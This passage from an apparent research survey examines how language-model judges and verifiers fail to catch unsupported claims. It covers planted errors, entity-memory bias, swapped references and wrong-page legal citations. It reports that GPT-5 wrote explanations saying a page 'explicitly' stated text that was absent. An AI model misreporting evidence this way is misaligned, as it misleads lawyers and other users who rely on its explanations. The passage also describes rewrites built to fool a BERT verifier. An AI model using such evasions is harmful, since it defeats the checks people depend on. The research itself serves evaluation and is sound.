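In the top row, 294 of 375 attacks seemed to work, but only one kept the false claim. Some gap is expected there, because leaving out details tends to remove whatever made the claim false. The informal rewrites are a fairer illustration, and most of those that seemed to work didn't keep the false claim either. But the BERT verifier does have a real weakness. It accepted more than half of the false claims after GPT-4.1 rewrote them in complex sentences without changing their meaning.

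A similarity score is a poor substitute for this check. When Cen and colleagues kept only successful rewrites whose vectors were close to the original's, GPT-4.1's success rate with rewrites that left out details fell only from 41.1% to 40.3%. In another small test, they had GPT-4.1 repair 40 successful but invalid rewrites. All 40 then passed the check, but only nine still fooled the verifier.

AtomEval also makes mistakes. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 87.5% of the rewrites they judged, and the annotators rejected about 19% of those it had passed as valid. Its second step depends on an NLI model, so it might miss role reversals for the same reason that other NLI models do.

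### Errors that annotators missed

Instead of planting errors, researchers can collect the ones that language models make unprompted, but then people have to find them. The people who labeled RAGTruth, the set of model answers that Sinha used, missed many. For *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model review 2,675 RAGTruth responses, and two of the researchers then examined the 1,546 cases where the model disagreed with the original labels. They found at least one error in 676 responses originally marked as clean. Under the original labels, a verifier that correctly flagged any of these responses would have been scored as raising a false alarm.

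Many of the missed errors keep the source's vocabulary. In one source, an illness affected 100 people, 95 passengers and five crew. The response changed this to 100 passengers and five crew. Across all the changed responses, the review added 3,540 passages. Of these, 39% overgeneralised from the source, 25% got a number or a logical step wrong, and 18% presented an inference as a fact.

Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) had a similar experience in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, when they built FINAL, a test in which a model must find and describe every error in a news summary. They started with an existing dataset and found errors in 128 of the 500 summaries labelled consistent. In both projects, a language model suggested where to look, so errors that neither the model nor the original annotators noticed are probably still there.

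### Which error types get through

Older metrics differed in which errors they caught. Pagnoni and colleagues found that each had its own strengths and weaknesses across FRANK's categories. Tang and colleagues combined nine datasets into a benchmark called AggreFact and found that no metric was best for every type of error. Gharsallah and colleagues recall that ROUGE, a standard word-overlap score for summaries, sometimes rose as researchers added more errors, when it should have fallen.

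InFi-Check has the most detailed results for language-model judges, but its main scores measure whether a model identifies the right type of error. GPT-4o never correctly identified any of the 30 reversed links, but it flagged 12 of them as some other error, which would be enough to reject the claim. The table instead counts the claims that each model passed as error-free. InFi-Checker is a small Qwen3 model that Bai and colleagues trained on 15,660 examples made with the same strategies as the test.

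| Planted error | Claims | Passed by GPT-4o | Passed by DeepSeek-V3.2 | Passed by o3 | Passed by InFi-Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong predicate | 85 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong entity | 21 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Wrong circumstance | 29 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong reference or merged sentences | 64 | 4 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Reversed link | 30 | 18 | 15 | 11 | 1 |
| Information from outside the source | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
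| False acceptance rate | 267 | 10% | 13% | 7% | 1% |
| False alarm rate | 252 | 8% | 5% | 12% | 12% |

A few replies were unreadable and count as neither passed nor flagged. GPT-4o accepted only 4% of the claims with wrong predicates, which keep the right names but change the verb between them. It accepted 60% of the claims with reversed links, although with 30 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%.

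These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better, but newer models did not always score higher in this test. GPT-5 correctly passed only 41% of the error-free claims, though its replies to some of the rest may have been unreadable.

Planted errors also seem easier to detect than natural ones. When Bai and colleagues tested the same models on FRANK, whose errors come from real summarising programs, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy fell from 90.0% to 76.7% and InFi-Checker's from 93.5% to 80.8%. FRANK's annotators often disagreed, which probably accounts for part of the drop.

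FINAL sets a harder task, because the model has to find each error and explain it. The best of four large models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found 67% of the errors, and 66% of the errors it reported were real. Peisakhovsky and colleagues sorted a sample of the missed errors into four kinds. One kind combines correct facts wrongly, as when a source calls a space mission groundbreaking and the summary applies the word to the research that followed. The most common kind was a detail that is true in the world but missing from the source. When annotators replaced such details with false ones, the model caught 88.1% of the false details.

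Peisakhovsky and colleagues also tried asking each model whether the summary was consistent, and asking for a list of errors only if the answer was no. On average, the share of errors found fell from 57% to 42%, while the share of reported errors that were real rose from about 64% to 76%. A developer who needs only a yes-or-no verdict may therefore get fewer false acceptances by asking for errors from the start and rejecting the claim if the model lists any.

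Gharsallah and colleagues tested judges by adding more and more errors to a correct answer and checking whether its score kept falling. A method that splits the answer into claims and compares each with a reference answer tracked the errors better than a language model asked for an overall judgement. But their edits seldom change only the relations between entities. In their published example, the date of the Declaration of Independence changes from July 1776 to August 1781 and British rule becomes Spanish, so a simple comparison of names and dates would catch many of the errors.

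### Swapped speakers and altered numbers

*Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026), a study of meeting assistants, gives the clearest evidence that a judge can detect swapped roles. Its judge, GPT-5.2 with a scoring guide, reads a meeting transcript, a question and an assistant's answer, then scores the answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and for completeness. A score of 3 or less on either scale counts as a failure.

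The judge was tested on 239 answers that it had scored at least 4 on both scales before GPT-5.2 planted one error in each. GPT-5.2 also had to quote the transcript passage that contradicted each error, and a program confirmed that the quotation appeared in the transcript.

| Planted error | Answers | Caught | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong time or order | 12 | 12 | 0% |
| Statement given to the wrong speaker | 95 | 93 | 2% |
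| Claim reversed | 58 | 55 | 5% |
| Invented detail | 18 | 15 | 17% |
| Altered number | 56 | 44 | 21% |

Attributing a statement to the wrong speaker is a role error, and every name in the answer usually still appears in the transcript. The judge still caught 93 of 95 such errors. It was ten times as likely to miss an altered number. Altered numbers were the largest group of misses, making up 14 of the 20 according to the study's text, or 12 as implied by its table.

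All 20 missed answers scored 4, so the judge had marked them down as flawed or slightly incomplete. Flagging every answer that scored 4 would have caught them all, but it would also have flagged many correct answers. The test can't show how many, because it contained only answers with errors.

The result is impressive, but the conditions were favourable. The same model planted and judged the errors, and every error contradicted a passage it could quote. On a separate set of 90 answers with a wider range of faults, the judge found 81% of the bad answers, and 85% of the answers it flagged were bad.

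### What makes an error hard to catch

Long sources don't always prevent a judge from detecting errors. Some of the meeting transcripts have more than 1,000 turns, and detection was at least 80% on every one of them. Yu and colleagues did improve detection by splitting the texts, however. GPT-4o mini missed 37% of the answers with errors when it received the whole source and answer in one prompt. It missed 28% when they split the answer into claims and had it check each claim against overlapping 25-sentence passages of the source, then against the full source. Because they split both texts, the improvement can't be attributed to source length alone.

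Shorter stretches caused more false alarms. With the overlap fixed at five sentences, reducing the stretches from 25 sentences to 15 left detection almost unchanged at about 90%, but the share of flagged answers that really had errors fell from 77% to 68%. A short stretch may contain only half of the evidence for a correct claim. In the running example, the lawsuit could be in one stretch and the factory closure in the next, so neither stretch alone would support a true statement about both.

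How directly the source contradicts the claim seems to matter more. The judge for meetings did well on errors that a single quotation could disprove. A source is unlikely to contain a sentence denying that a factory closure led to a lawsuit, so a judge has to compare the dates and notice that the lawsuit came first. Overgeneralisations and inferences stated as facts are also hard to disprove with one quotation, because the claim goes beyond the source without contradicting it. Yu and colleagues found that their verifier could miss a change from a tentative statement to a definite one when the topic stayed the same.

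Altered numbers don't fit this explanation neatly, because they were harder to catch than swapped speakers even though the transcript contradicts both just as plainly. Khairy and colleagues suggest that a single changed digit does little to disturb an otherwise correct answer. But in InFi-Check, the three general-purpose models together missed only two of 87 circumstance errors, a typical example of which swaps the numbers of students and teachers killed in a shooting. How well a judge catches one kind of number error therefore may not predict how well it catches another.

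Training or tuning a verifier on a particular error can make it much better at catching that error. Khairy and colleagues refined their scoring guide on 150 answers that included swapped speakers, and InFi-Checker's training data included thousands of errors made with the same strategies as its test. The advantage shrinks on errors from other sources. InFi-Checker correctly labelled 89% of the reversed links in its own test but only 17% of the comparable errors in FRANK. However, FRANK's summaries often contain several errors, and the scoring penalises a model that labels only one.

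The labels used in training affect this too. Bai and colleagues trained a second version of the same Qwen3 model on the same examples, but with labels that showed only whether each claim contained an error. On their own test, its balanced accuracy rose from 51.2% without training to 82.7%. On FRANK it stayed at about 72%, and it did worse than the untrained model on four of six other benchmarks. The first version, which was also trained to quote evidence, name the error and correct it, improved on all six.

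## Judges that rely on memory of the named entities

A language model can accept an unsupported claim without relying on word overlap, because the names can prompt it to answer from what it learned in training instead of from the evidence. Suppose the evidence is that Google advertises on YouTube and the claim is that Google owns YouTube. The claim is true, but this evidence doesn't support it, so a verdict of "supported" is a false acceptance. HANS can't reveal this error because it names no real people or companies.

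### The same names with a different relation

In the Levy/Holt dataset, the premise and hypothesis of each pair name the same two entities and differ only in the relation. In one pair, the premise is that George Bush was the Governor of Texas, and the hypothesis is that he is a politician from Texas. Entity overlap is 1 for every pair, so it can't help a model tell entailments from non-entailments. The hardest part of the dataset has 1,784 test pairs in which the inference holds in only one direction, and half of them are entailments. For example, a drink that consists chiefly of alcohol contains alcohol, but one that contains alcohol may be mostly water.

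McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, used these pairs to test three models that are now old: Meta's LLaMA-65B, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM-540B. They were looking for attestation bias, a tendency to accept a hypothesis that the training text probably contained, whatever the premise. They couldn't search the training text itself, so they used each model's own opinion as a stand-in:

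1. They gave the model the hypothesis alone and asked whether it was true, false or unknown. If the model answered "true", they counted the hypothesis as attested.
2. They replaced the premise's relation with a random one that suited the same types of entity. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", which doesn't make him a politician.
3. They asked whether the new premise entailed the hypothesis, and compared the answers for attested and unattested hypotheses.

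GPT-3.5 wrongly accepted 41.3% of the attested hypotheses (those it already judged true) and 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true lowered its rates only slightly, to 39.0% and 17.6%.

McKenna and colleagues read the random premises and found that 9.6% entailed the hypothesis by accident, so some of these acceptances were correct. Both rates are therefore somewhat too high, but the accidents could explain the gap between them only if most involved attested hypotheses.

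### Changing the names

A second experiment changed the entities but kept both relations, so the correct label stayed the same. For example, "India exports tons of rice" became "location X exports tons of food Y". Other versions used real names of the same types, either rare or common in news text. The table gives the false acceptance rate, then the false alarm rate, both calculated from the published precision and recall.

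| Names in the pair | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA-65B | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56%, 8% | 34%, 32% | 28%, 24% |
| Type labels | 41%, 24% | 30%, 33% | 13%, 49% |
| Rare real names | 35%, 34% | 36%, 36% | 26%, 41% |
| Common real names | 25%, 45% | 26%, 46% | 22%, 48% |

McKenna and colleagues conclude that names act as "indices" to memorised statements. When common names replaced the originals, GPT-3.5 made fewer than half as many false acceptances, but its false alarm rate rose from 8% to 45% and its balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 68% to 65%. Familiar facts had made the model more likely to answer "entailment" whether or not that was right, so removing them made it more cautious but no better at judging relations.

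Common names caused more false alarms than rare ones in all three models. McKenna and colleagues infer that a model reasons less well about entities that appear more often in its training data. A model may also be able to recognise a new statement as false more easily when the names in it appeared often in training.

### Relative frequency bias

The models also showed relative frequency bias, which is the tendency to accept a hypothesis if its verb is more common in ordinary text than the premise's verb. Given "Orrin Power sued Tellwood Solar", a biased model would be too ready to conclude that Orrin Power paid Tellwood Solar, because "paid" is more common than "sued".

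The rule often works because general words tend to be more common than specific ones, and a specific statement entails a general one, as "she sprints" entails "she runs". To test for the bias, McKenna and colleagues estimated frequencies from Google's counts of phrases in books, then used random premises with type labels in place of names. False acceptances were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely when the hypothesis had the more common relation.

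In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) found the same bias in newer models. They split Levy/Holt into pairs where the frequency rule gives the right answer and pairs where it gives the wrong one. Llama-3-70B scored 84.3 out of 100 on the first group and 70.6 on the second. Three smaller models, including one distilled from DeepSeek-R1, scored 8 to 12 points lower on the second group than on the first.

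Fine-tuning on another inference dataset widened the gap for all four models, to between 16 and 25 points, mainly by raising scores on the pairs that fit the rule. Scores on the other pairs rose or fell by less than three points, so a developer who looked only at the overall score would think the model had become better at inference in general.

### Pooling answers about other entities

Attestation bias also outlived the models in which McKenna and colleagues found it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, tested a later version of GPT-3.5 and Llama3-70B, and proposed a repair that turns the bias to use. To decide whether one relation entails another, their program takes four steps:

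1. It asks the model what type of thing each entity is, such as a company or a medicine.
2. It asks the model for about ten other pairs of entities, of the same types, for which the premise is true.
3. It puts each pair into both premise and hypothesis, and asks whether the first entails the second.
4. It averages the model's scores for "entailment".

Suppose the question is whether "Orrin Power sued Tellwood Solar" entails "Orrin Power acquired Tellwood Solar". The model might offer Oracle and Google, or Apple and Samsung, as examples of companies that sued each other. Neither lawsuit accompanied an acquisition, so even a model that answers purely from memory will reject the inference. An inference that swaps the two companies' roles is harder to reject, because Samsung also sued Apple.

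In the table, a score of 0 is no better than accepting every pair, and 100 is perfect. Memory matches the label when the hypothesis is entailed and the model classifies it as true from memory, or when it isn't entailed and the model doesn't classify it as true.

| Pairs | GPT-3.5, asked directly | GPT-3.5, pooled | Llama3-70B, asked directly | Llama3-70B, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23.9 | 35.5 | 36.7 | 50.9 |
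| Memory agrees with the label | 82.0 | 56.1 | 81.1 | 69.6 |
| Memory conflicts with the label | 0.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 23.8 |

Pooling helps overall, but a score of 23.8 on the conflicting pairs is still poor, and both models did worse on pairs where they had been getting the right answer from memory. Most of the benefit for GPT-3.5 came from the first substitute pair, which raised its overall score to 31.2, so a developer could save queries by using fewer pairs. The method also strengthened relative frequency bias, and Liu and colleagues attribute the increase to the model's choice of popular entities. It estimates only whether one relation usually accompanies another, which isn't the same as entailment and is little help with a claim that gets the date of a particular lawsuit wrong.

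### Grading against a swapped reference

A similar conflict arises in grading question-answering systems. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to decide whether a candidate answer to a question matches a reference answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference with a wrong answer. A judge that followed its instructions would then accept a candidate that repeated the wrong answer and reject one that gave the original reference answer.

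They tested 13 judges with two main kinds of swap. A random swap used another answer of the same entity type from the same dataset. For example, Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* became Bing Russell. A plausible swap used a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5. The table shows how many points of accuracy three judges lost, with the random swap first.

| Dataset | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
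|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 59.8, 13.2 | 48.7, 22.0 | 2.3, 1.3 |
| NQ-Open (questions typed into Google) | 33.4, 3.5 | 37.3, 13.0 | 2.8, 1.2 |
| FreshQA (includes facts that change) | 26.2, 1.4 | 32.8, 8.4 | 2.4, 0.3 |
| PopQA (mostly "who" questions) | 13.5, 0.2 | 27.1, 10.9 | 0.4, 0.0 |

Random swaps on SciQ caused the largest losses. Lee and colleagues suggest that models encode settled scientific facts strongly and that an absurd reference conflicts more sharply with those facts. On PopQA, by contrast, replacing one person with another still leaves a sensible answer. Swapping in a famous person also caused larger losses than swapping in an obscure one, and judges followed the reference less on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly.

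One control makes memory a convincing explanation. When the new reference was the judge's own wrong answer to the question, almost all of the accuracy loss disappeared, so the judges could follow a wrong reference when it matched their own answer.

Many of the errors were false rejections. After random swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 86% of the candidates that matched the new reference, but wrongly accepted only 14.5% of those that gave the original answer. Llama-3.3-70B made both errors often, at 70% and 58% respectively. Qwen-2.5-72B wrongly accepted 77% of the candidates that gave the original answer, so the type of error depends on the judge.

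Larger models didn't consistently lose fewer points. Training a model to reason before it answers seems to help more, since Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points on SciQ and its "thinking" version lost 13.8. But prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step increased its loss from 48.7 points to 66.2. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which this prompt had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all 50 GPT-4o had relied on remembered facts over the reference. An explicit instruction to use only the reference reduced the loss to 34.1 points.

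A judge has some reason to reject a reference answer that names Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy, and an answer of a few words is easier to disregard than a news article. Lee and colleagues tested only question answering and don't extend their result to fact verification. GPT-5's small losses also show that the problem isn't built into every language model.

### When memory helps

Using a model's memory to discount bad evidence may help a developer who wants to know if a claim is true, but it is an error when the task is to decide whether a page supports the claim.

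Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, score models by the first standard. They asked seven models about each claim several times without evidence, and counted a model as confident if it always gave the same answer. Then they supplied evidence that conflicted with that answer. When the evidence was misleading, DeepSeek-V3 kept 72% of its confident correct answers and Llama3-8B kept 30%. Llama3-8B's result would be better for a citation checker.

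A judge's memory helps neither kind of user when it is wrong. Given accurate evidence, the seven models corrected only 25% to 44% of their confident mistakes. DeepSeek-V3 corrected 41% of its confident mistakes, but 67% of those it had made without confidence.

Some models were more likely to follow evidence about events after their training. Llama3-8B corrected 95% of its confident mistakes about recent events, against 31% in the main test. But all the claims about recent events were true, so a model that accepted every claim that came with evidence would have scored 100%.

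A large model can judge claims well from memory. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026), GPT-4.1 averaged 84.0 out of 100 across nine datasets without looking anything up. Phi-4-mini, a much smaller model, averaged 76.5 with retrieved documents and 69.1 without. On multilingual claims, however, Phi-4-mini with documents scored higher than GPT-4.1, 73.0 to 62.8.

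Memory was much less useful for subtle scientific errors. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2025) planted an error in each of 1,001 answers from a Reddit science forum by negating a statement or replacing a term, such as "DNA" with "RNA". The models received no source text. GPT-4o correctly judged 67% of answers shown one at a time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

When Wang and colleagues asked models to point to a replaced term, 61% of the 5,826 wrong locations were unrelated to the planted error. They describe these as "salient distractors", prominent terms that draw the model's attention. Their breakdown only partly supports this, since generic phrases made up 35.1% of the wrong locations, technical terms 12.5% and named entities 8.8%. The models often failed to find the error, but they seldom chose a name instead. The test also gave them no source text, so it measures what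 a model knows rather than whether it can judge support.

### Telling memory from overlap

One check is to delete evidence, as Atanasova and colleagues did. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, had models label FEVER claims and cite the sentences behind each verdict. They removed those sentences, asked again, and measured how much of the original accuracy disappeared:

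sensitivity = 1 − (accuracy after removal ÷ accuracy before removal)

A verifier that relied on the cited sentences should switch to "not enough information" and score near 100%. GPT-4o-mini scored 54.9% and Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.8%. After ordinary fine-tuning on FEVER, Llama had 96.2% accuracy with full evidence but only 10.8% sensitivity.

Deng and colleagues then trained Llama on each claim twice, once with its evidence and once without, using "not enough information" as the correct answer for the version without evidence. Sensitivity rose to 99.1%, and accuracy with full evidence was 95.7%. Accuracy fell more on Climate-FEVER, to 74.9%, compared with 84.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

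They attribute the low sensitivity to memory, but their test can't separate memory from entity overlap. The sentences left after a deletion can still name the claim's subject, so a verifier that matched names would also keep its verdict. For the fine-tuned model, a third possible explanation is that its training data left out claims labelled "not enough information", so training did little to teach it that answer.

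A cleaner test changes either memory or overlap and holds the other fixed.

| Change | Entity overlap | Memory of the claim | Likely cause if false acceptances fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the same new names in claim and evidence | Unchanged | Removed | Memory |
| Put new names in the evidence only | Falls | Unchanged | Overlap |
| Compare claims the model believes with claims it doesn't | Same for both | Differs | Memory, if the rate is lower for claims it doesn't believe |

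McKenna and colleagues ran versions of the first and third tests, and the results suggest that memory explains only part of the problem. With type labels instead of names, GPT-3.5 still accepted 41% of the non-entailed pairs, down from 56%. With random premises, it accepted 18.8% of the hypotheses that it didn't already label as true. Overlap could explain some of those errors, as could verb frequency and random premises that happened to entail the hypothesis. The second test would help separate these causes, but the researchers didn't run it.

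A developer can run all three on existing test claims, but invented names such as Orrin Power and Tellwood Solar only work for measuring overlap. To find errors caused by memory, the test also needs famous names and evidence that does not support, or contradicts, what most people know about them.

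## Citation checks that accept a source on the right topic

A citation points readers to a source that should support a statement. Checking one involves three questions:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Is it on the right topic?
3. Does it support the statement?

The sources that Google listed for the Wolf River answer existed and were roughly on topic, but none supported the statement about a lawsuit. A verifier that checks only whether sources exist and are on topic would accept them.

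### Real sources that don't support the statement

AI systems that write cited reports are often better at linking to working, relevant pages than at getting the facts right. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. Their links mostly worked and led to relevant pages, but factual accuracy was the weakest of the three measures for every provider. More searching lowered accuracy but left the other two measures stable, so a developer who tracked only those two would miss the decline.

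*OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations of real sources in AI answers to unsolved biomedical questions. A language-model judge found that 37.4% of the sources supported the statement they were cited for, 46.7% supported part of it, and 15.9% were the wrong paper.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) checks only whether cited web addresses exist, and treats whether the sources support the claims as a separate problem.

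All three questions matter in court. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, counted more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. They also planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs (lawyers' written arguments to a court) and had language models look for the errors. The models could search legal databases and the web for up to 30 steps. The table shows the results for GPT-5, which caught the most errors.

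| Planted error | Caught by GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| The cited case doesn't exist | 100% |
| The case name and the reference belong to different cases | 100% |
| A quotation has a word or two replaced | 95.2% |
| The brief misstates what the case decided | 83.2% |
| The page number is wrong | 52.8% |

GPT-5 also raised many false alarms, and only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained a real error. Some false alarms were about whether a cited case existed. The test included 132 correct citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, could not find. GPT-5 flagged 25% of them, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66%.

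The low figure for wrong pages is partly due to limited access. About a fifth of the opinions that the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, so a model could not have checked the cited page in those cases. Giving the model the text of the cited page is a fairer test of its judgement.

### Changing only the page

Verma (2026) ran such a test in *Is this Citation on Point?*, using about 2,000 real citations from US court opinions and several hundred from briefs. Verma included only citations offered as direct support for a legal rule, not those that record a case's history or give background.

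Each model received a paragraph with one citation marked. If the citation gave a page, the model also received the text of that page, and otherwise the whole cited opinion. It then had to say whether the citation was "on point", meaning that the source supported the statement, and explain why. The original citations counted as supported. Verma made unsupported ones in three ways:

- Easy: replace the citation with one to an unrelated case.
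- Medium: replace it with another case cited earlier in the same document. The collection of briefs lacked the preceding paragraphs, so this was possible only for court opinions.
- Hard: keep the case and change only the page, for example from "500 U.S. at 105" to "500 U.S. at 112".

In the running example, a hard error would be to cite, for the claim that Orrin Power sued Tellwood Solar over unpaid invoices, a page of a court's judgment that only describes the Hull factory. The page would come from the right case and might name both companies, but it would not support the claim.

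Verma tested fourteen model configurations. The table shows seven of them and the range for all fourteen. The first, second, third and fifth columns of figures give the share of errors caught.

| Model | Opinions: unrelated case | Opinions: case from same document | Opinions: wrong page | Opinions: false alarm rate | Briefs: wrong page | Briefs: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 34.9% | 79.6% | 50.8% |
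| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 87.5% | 55.5% | 11.6% | 77.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.6% | 90.2% | 48.5% | 15.6% | 64.0% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.8% | 93.0% | 44.3% | 7.7% | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 11.0% | 82.7% | 11.9% |
| All fourteen | 95–100% | 74–93% | 37–61% | 4–44% | 52–83% | 5–52% |

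On briefs, the models caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases. They accepted 39% to 64% of the wrong pages on court opinions and 17% to 49% on briefs. The figures for briefs are less certain because at most 145 of those citations gave a page that Verma could change. Verma suggests that briefs may make narrower statements, so that a wrong page stands out more, but did not test this.

GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages in court opinions, but it also flagged more than a third of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 had the fewest false alarms but missed the most wrong pages, so much of the difference between these two models is in how strict they are. GPT-5.4 improved when it reasoned before answering, catching 11 percentage points more of the wrong pages in opinions with slightly fewer false alarms.

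The false alarm rates appear to cover all valid citations, most of which give no page number. The proper comparison for the wrong-page results is the false alarm rate for valid citations that give a page number, which may be different.

### Explanations that refer to missing words

To find out why models accept wrong pages, Verma read GPT-5's explanations for accepting them. One passage cited a case about bonds for a Trump casino and quoted the court as saying that a doctrine of securities law "merely reflects the unremarkable proposition that statements must be analyzed in context". The quotation is on page 364, but Verma had changed the citation to page 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation, explaining that the case "explicitly says" that a court must consider an alleged misrepresentation in context. Page 371 contains no such sentence.

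About two thirds of the misses had explanations like this, which claimed that the page "expressly" or "explicitly" said something that wasn't there. GPT-5 may have adapted the words from the passage it was checking, or recalled the opinion from training. Either way, a lawyer who read only the explanation would think GPT-5 had found the supporting text.

Most of the hard examples contained a verbatim quotation. In 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words did not appear on the substituted page. A text search could have flagged these, but it would also flag valid quotations in which a lawyer had changed a letter or left out a phrase. In the other 8%, the words presumably did appear on the page, so GPT-5 may have been right to accept some of those citations.

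Verma concludes that the models treat a shared topic as support. The results fit that explanation, since detection fell as the substituted text came closer to the original topic. But Verma didn't measure how many names or words each page shared with the passage, so the study can't show how much of the effect comes from entity overlap.

### A prompt that asks about the exact page

Verma then wrote a stricter prompt, called the page-grounded prompt, with instructions aimed at these errors:

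- Check that any quoted words appear in the text supplied, and reject the citation if they don't.
- Judge the supplied page, not the case as a whole.
- Accept the page only if it supports the specific claim. Covering the same area of law isn't enough.
- Don't state that the page "expressly states" something unless those words, or a close paraphrase, are there.

The prompt also included an example of a wrong page from the right case. The table shows results before and after the change.

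| Model | Opinions: wrong pages caught | Opinions: false alarm rate | Briefs: wrong pages caught | Briefs: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4% → 66.2% | 11.2% → 22.7% | 51.5% → 87.0% | 16.1% → 30.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.5% → 68.8% | 11.6% → 16.9% | 77.0% → 91.0% | 14.4% → 22.5% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% → 73.2% | 13.1% → 19.5% | 82.0% → 89.0% | 14.4% → 21.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% → 51.5% | 4.1% → 5.1% | 54.0% → 77.3% | 5.4% → 7.1% |
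| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% → 77.9% | 11.9% → 36.4% | 74.8% → 91.0% | 12.0% → 36.7% |

With the prompt, all fourteen configurations caught more wrong pages, with gains of 10 to 28 points on opinions and 7 to 36 on briefs. The false alarm rate also rose for every configuration, by 1 to 25 points. GPT-5 gained 14.1 points on examples with a verbatim quotation and 10.5 on those without, so the prompt did more than make it look for quoted words.

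Verma describes the models as "more skeptical overall, not more selective" because they also rejected more valid citations. That description fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false alarms rose by more than its detections, but it overstates the problem for Claude Opus 4.6. On court opinions, Opus's detection rate for wrong pages rose by 15 points, while its false alarm rate rose by one point.

When errors are rare, a prompt that raises the detection rate more than the false alarm rate can still create a lot of extra work. Suppose a court clerk checks 1,000 citations, of which 50 give the wrong page. If GPT-5 performed as it did on court opinions, it would catch about 28 of these errors with the first prompt and 34 with the second. False alarms would rise from about 110 to 161, so the clerk would review about 50 more valid citations to find six or seven more errors.

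The gains could also be smaller on new citations, because Verma wrote the prompt after reading GPT-5's errors on this test, and the added example is one of those errors.

### What wrong pages can and cannot test

Some of the test's labels may be wrong because a substituted page may support the statement by chance. Verma had three legal analysts label 23 citations from each collection. They agreed with the expected labels 88% of the time on opinions and 84% on briefs. Label errors at that rate could explain only part of the false acceptances on opinions. But the sample was small, and the analysts were given the whole cited opinion, while the models were given a single page.

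Citing a wrong page also differs from claiming a wrong relation. The casino page doesn't mention the legal doctrine at all, while the source for "Tellwood Solar sued Orrin Power" states a different relation from the one claimed. Khairy and colleagues' judge caught nearly all the swapped speakers, which the transcript contradicted. Verma's results therefore can't be used to estimate how often these models would accept swapped roles.

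In a small extra test, Verma replaced the correct case with one that the correct case criticises, which is a closer relation than sharing a topic. The models detected 68% to 95% of these substitutions, on about 35 examples. Verma suggests that such substitutions may be harder to catch than wrong pages, but the models detected a smaller share of wrong pages in opinions, 37% to 61%.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, changed the relation more directly by editing facts from Freebase and having ChatGPT turn the results into citations for answers. One kind of bad citation kept only the subject of the original fact. For example, an answer names a video game's soundtrack, and the citation is about a designer who worked on the game. Models often accepted such citations, which Hu and colleagues attribute to shared keywords. But the citation doesn't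 contain the soundtrack's name, so a simple name lookup would also catch this error.

Citations that support only part of an answer were harder to judge. In 200 such cases, people judged that the citations supported 58% of the facts in the answers, while GPT-4 put the share at 84%. Small models fine-tuned on the dataset scored above 90 out of 100 on its own test, but in these cases they accepted too few facts, only 18% or 19%. One of them scored 38 on 215 hand-labelled examples from another source.

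### The same trade-off in 2024

Researchers had found similar problems in older models. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) combined seven datasets of statements with cited evidence. The evidence supported half of the statements. The best models scored only about 80 out of 100, even after fine-tuning.

ExpertQA, which contains specialists' questions, was the hardest of the seven. GPT-4's published errors on it imply a false acceptance rate of 66% and a false alarm rate of 16%. With step-by-step reasoning, the rates were 53% and 28%. Stricter prompts for GPT-3.5 also mainly reduced false acceptances while increasing false alarms, and Verma's prompt partly did the same two years later.

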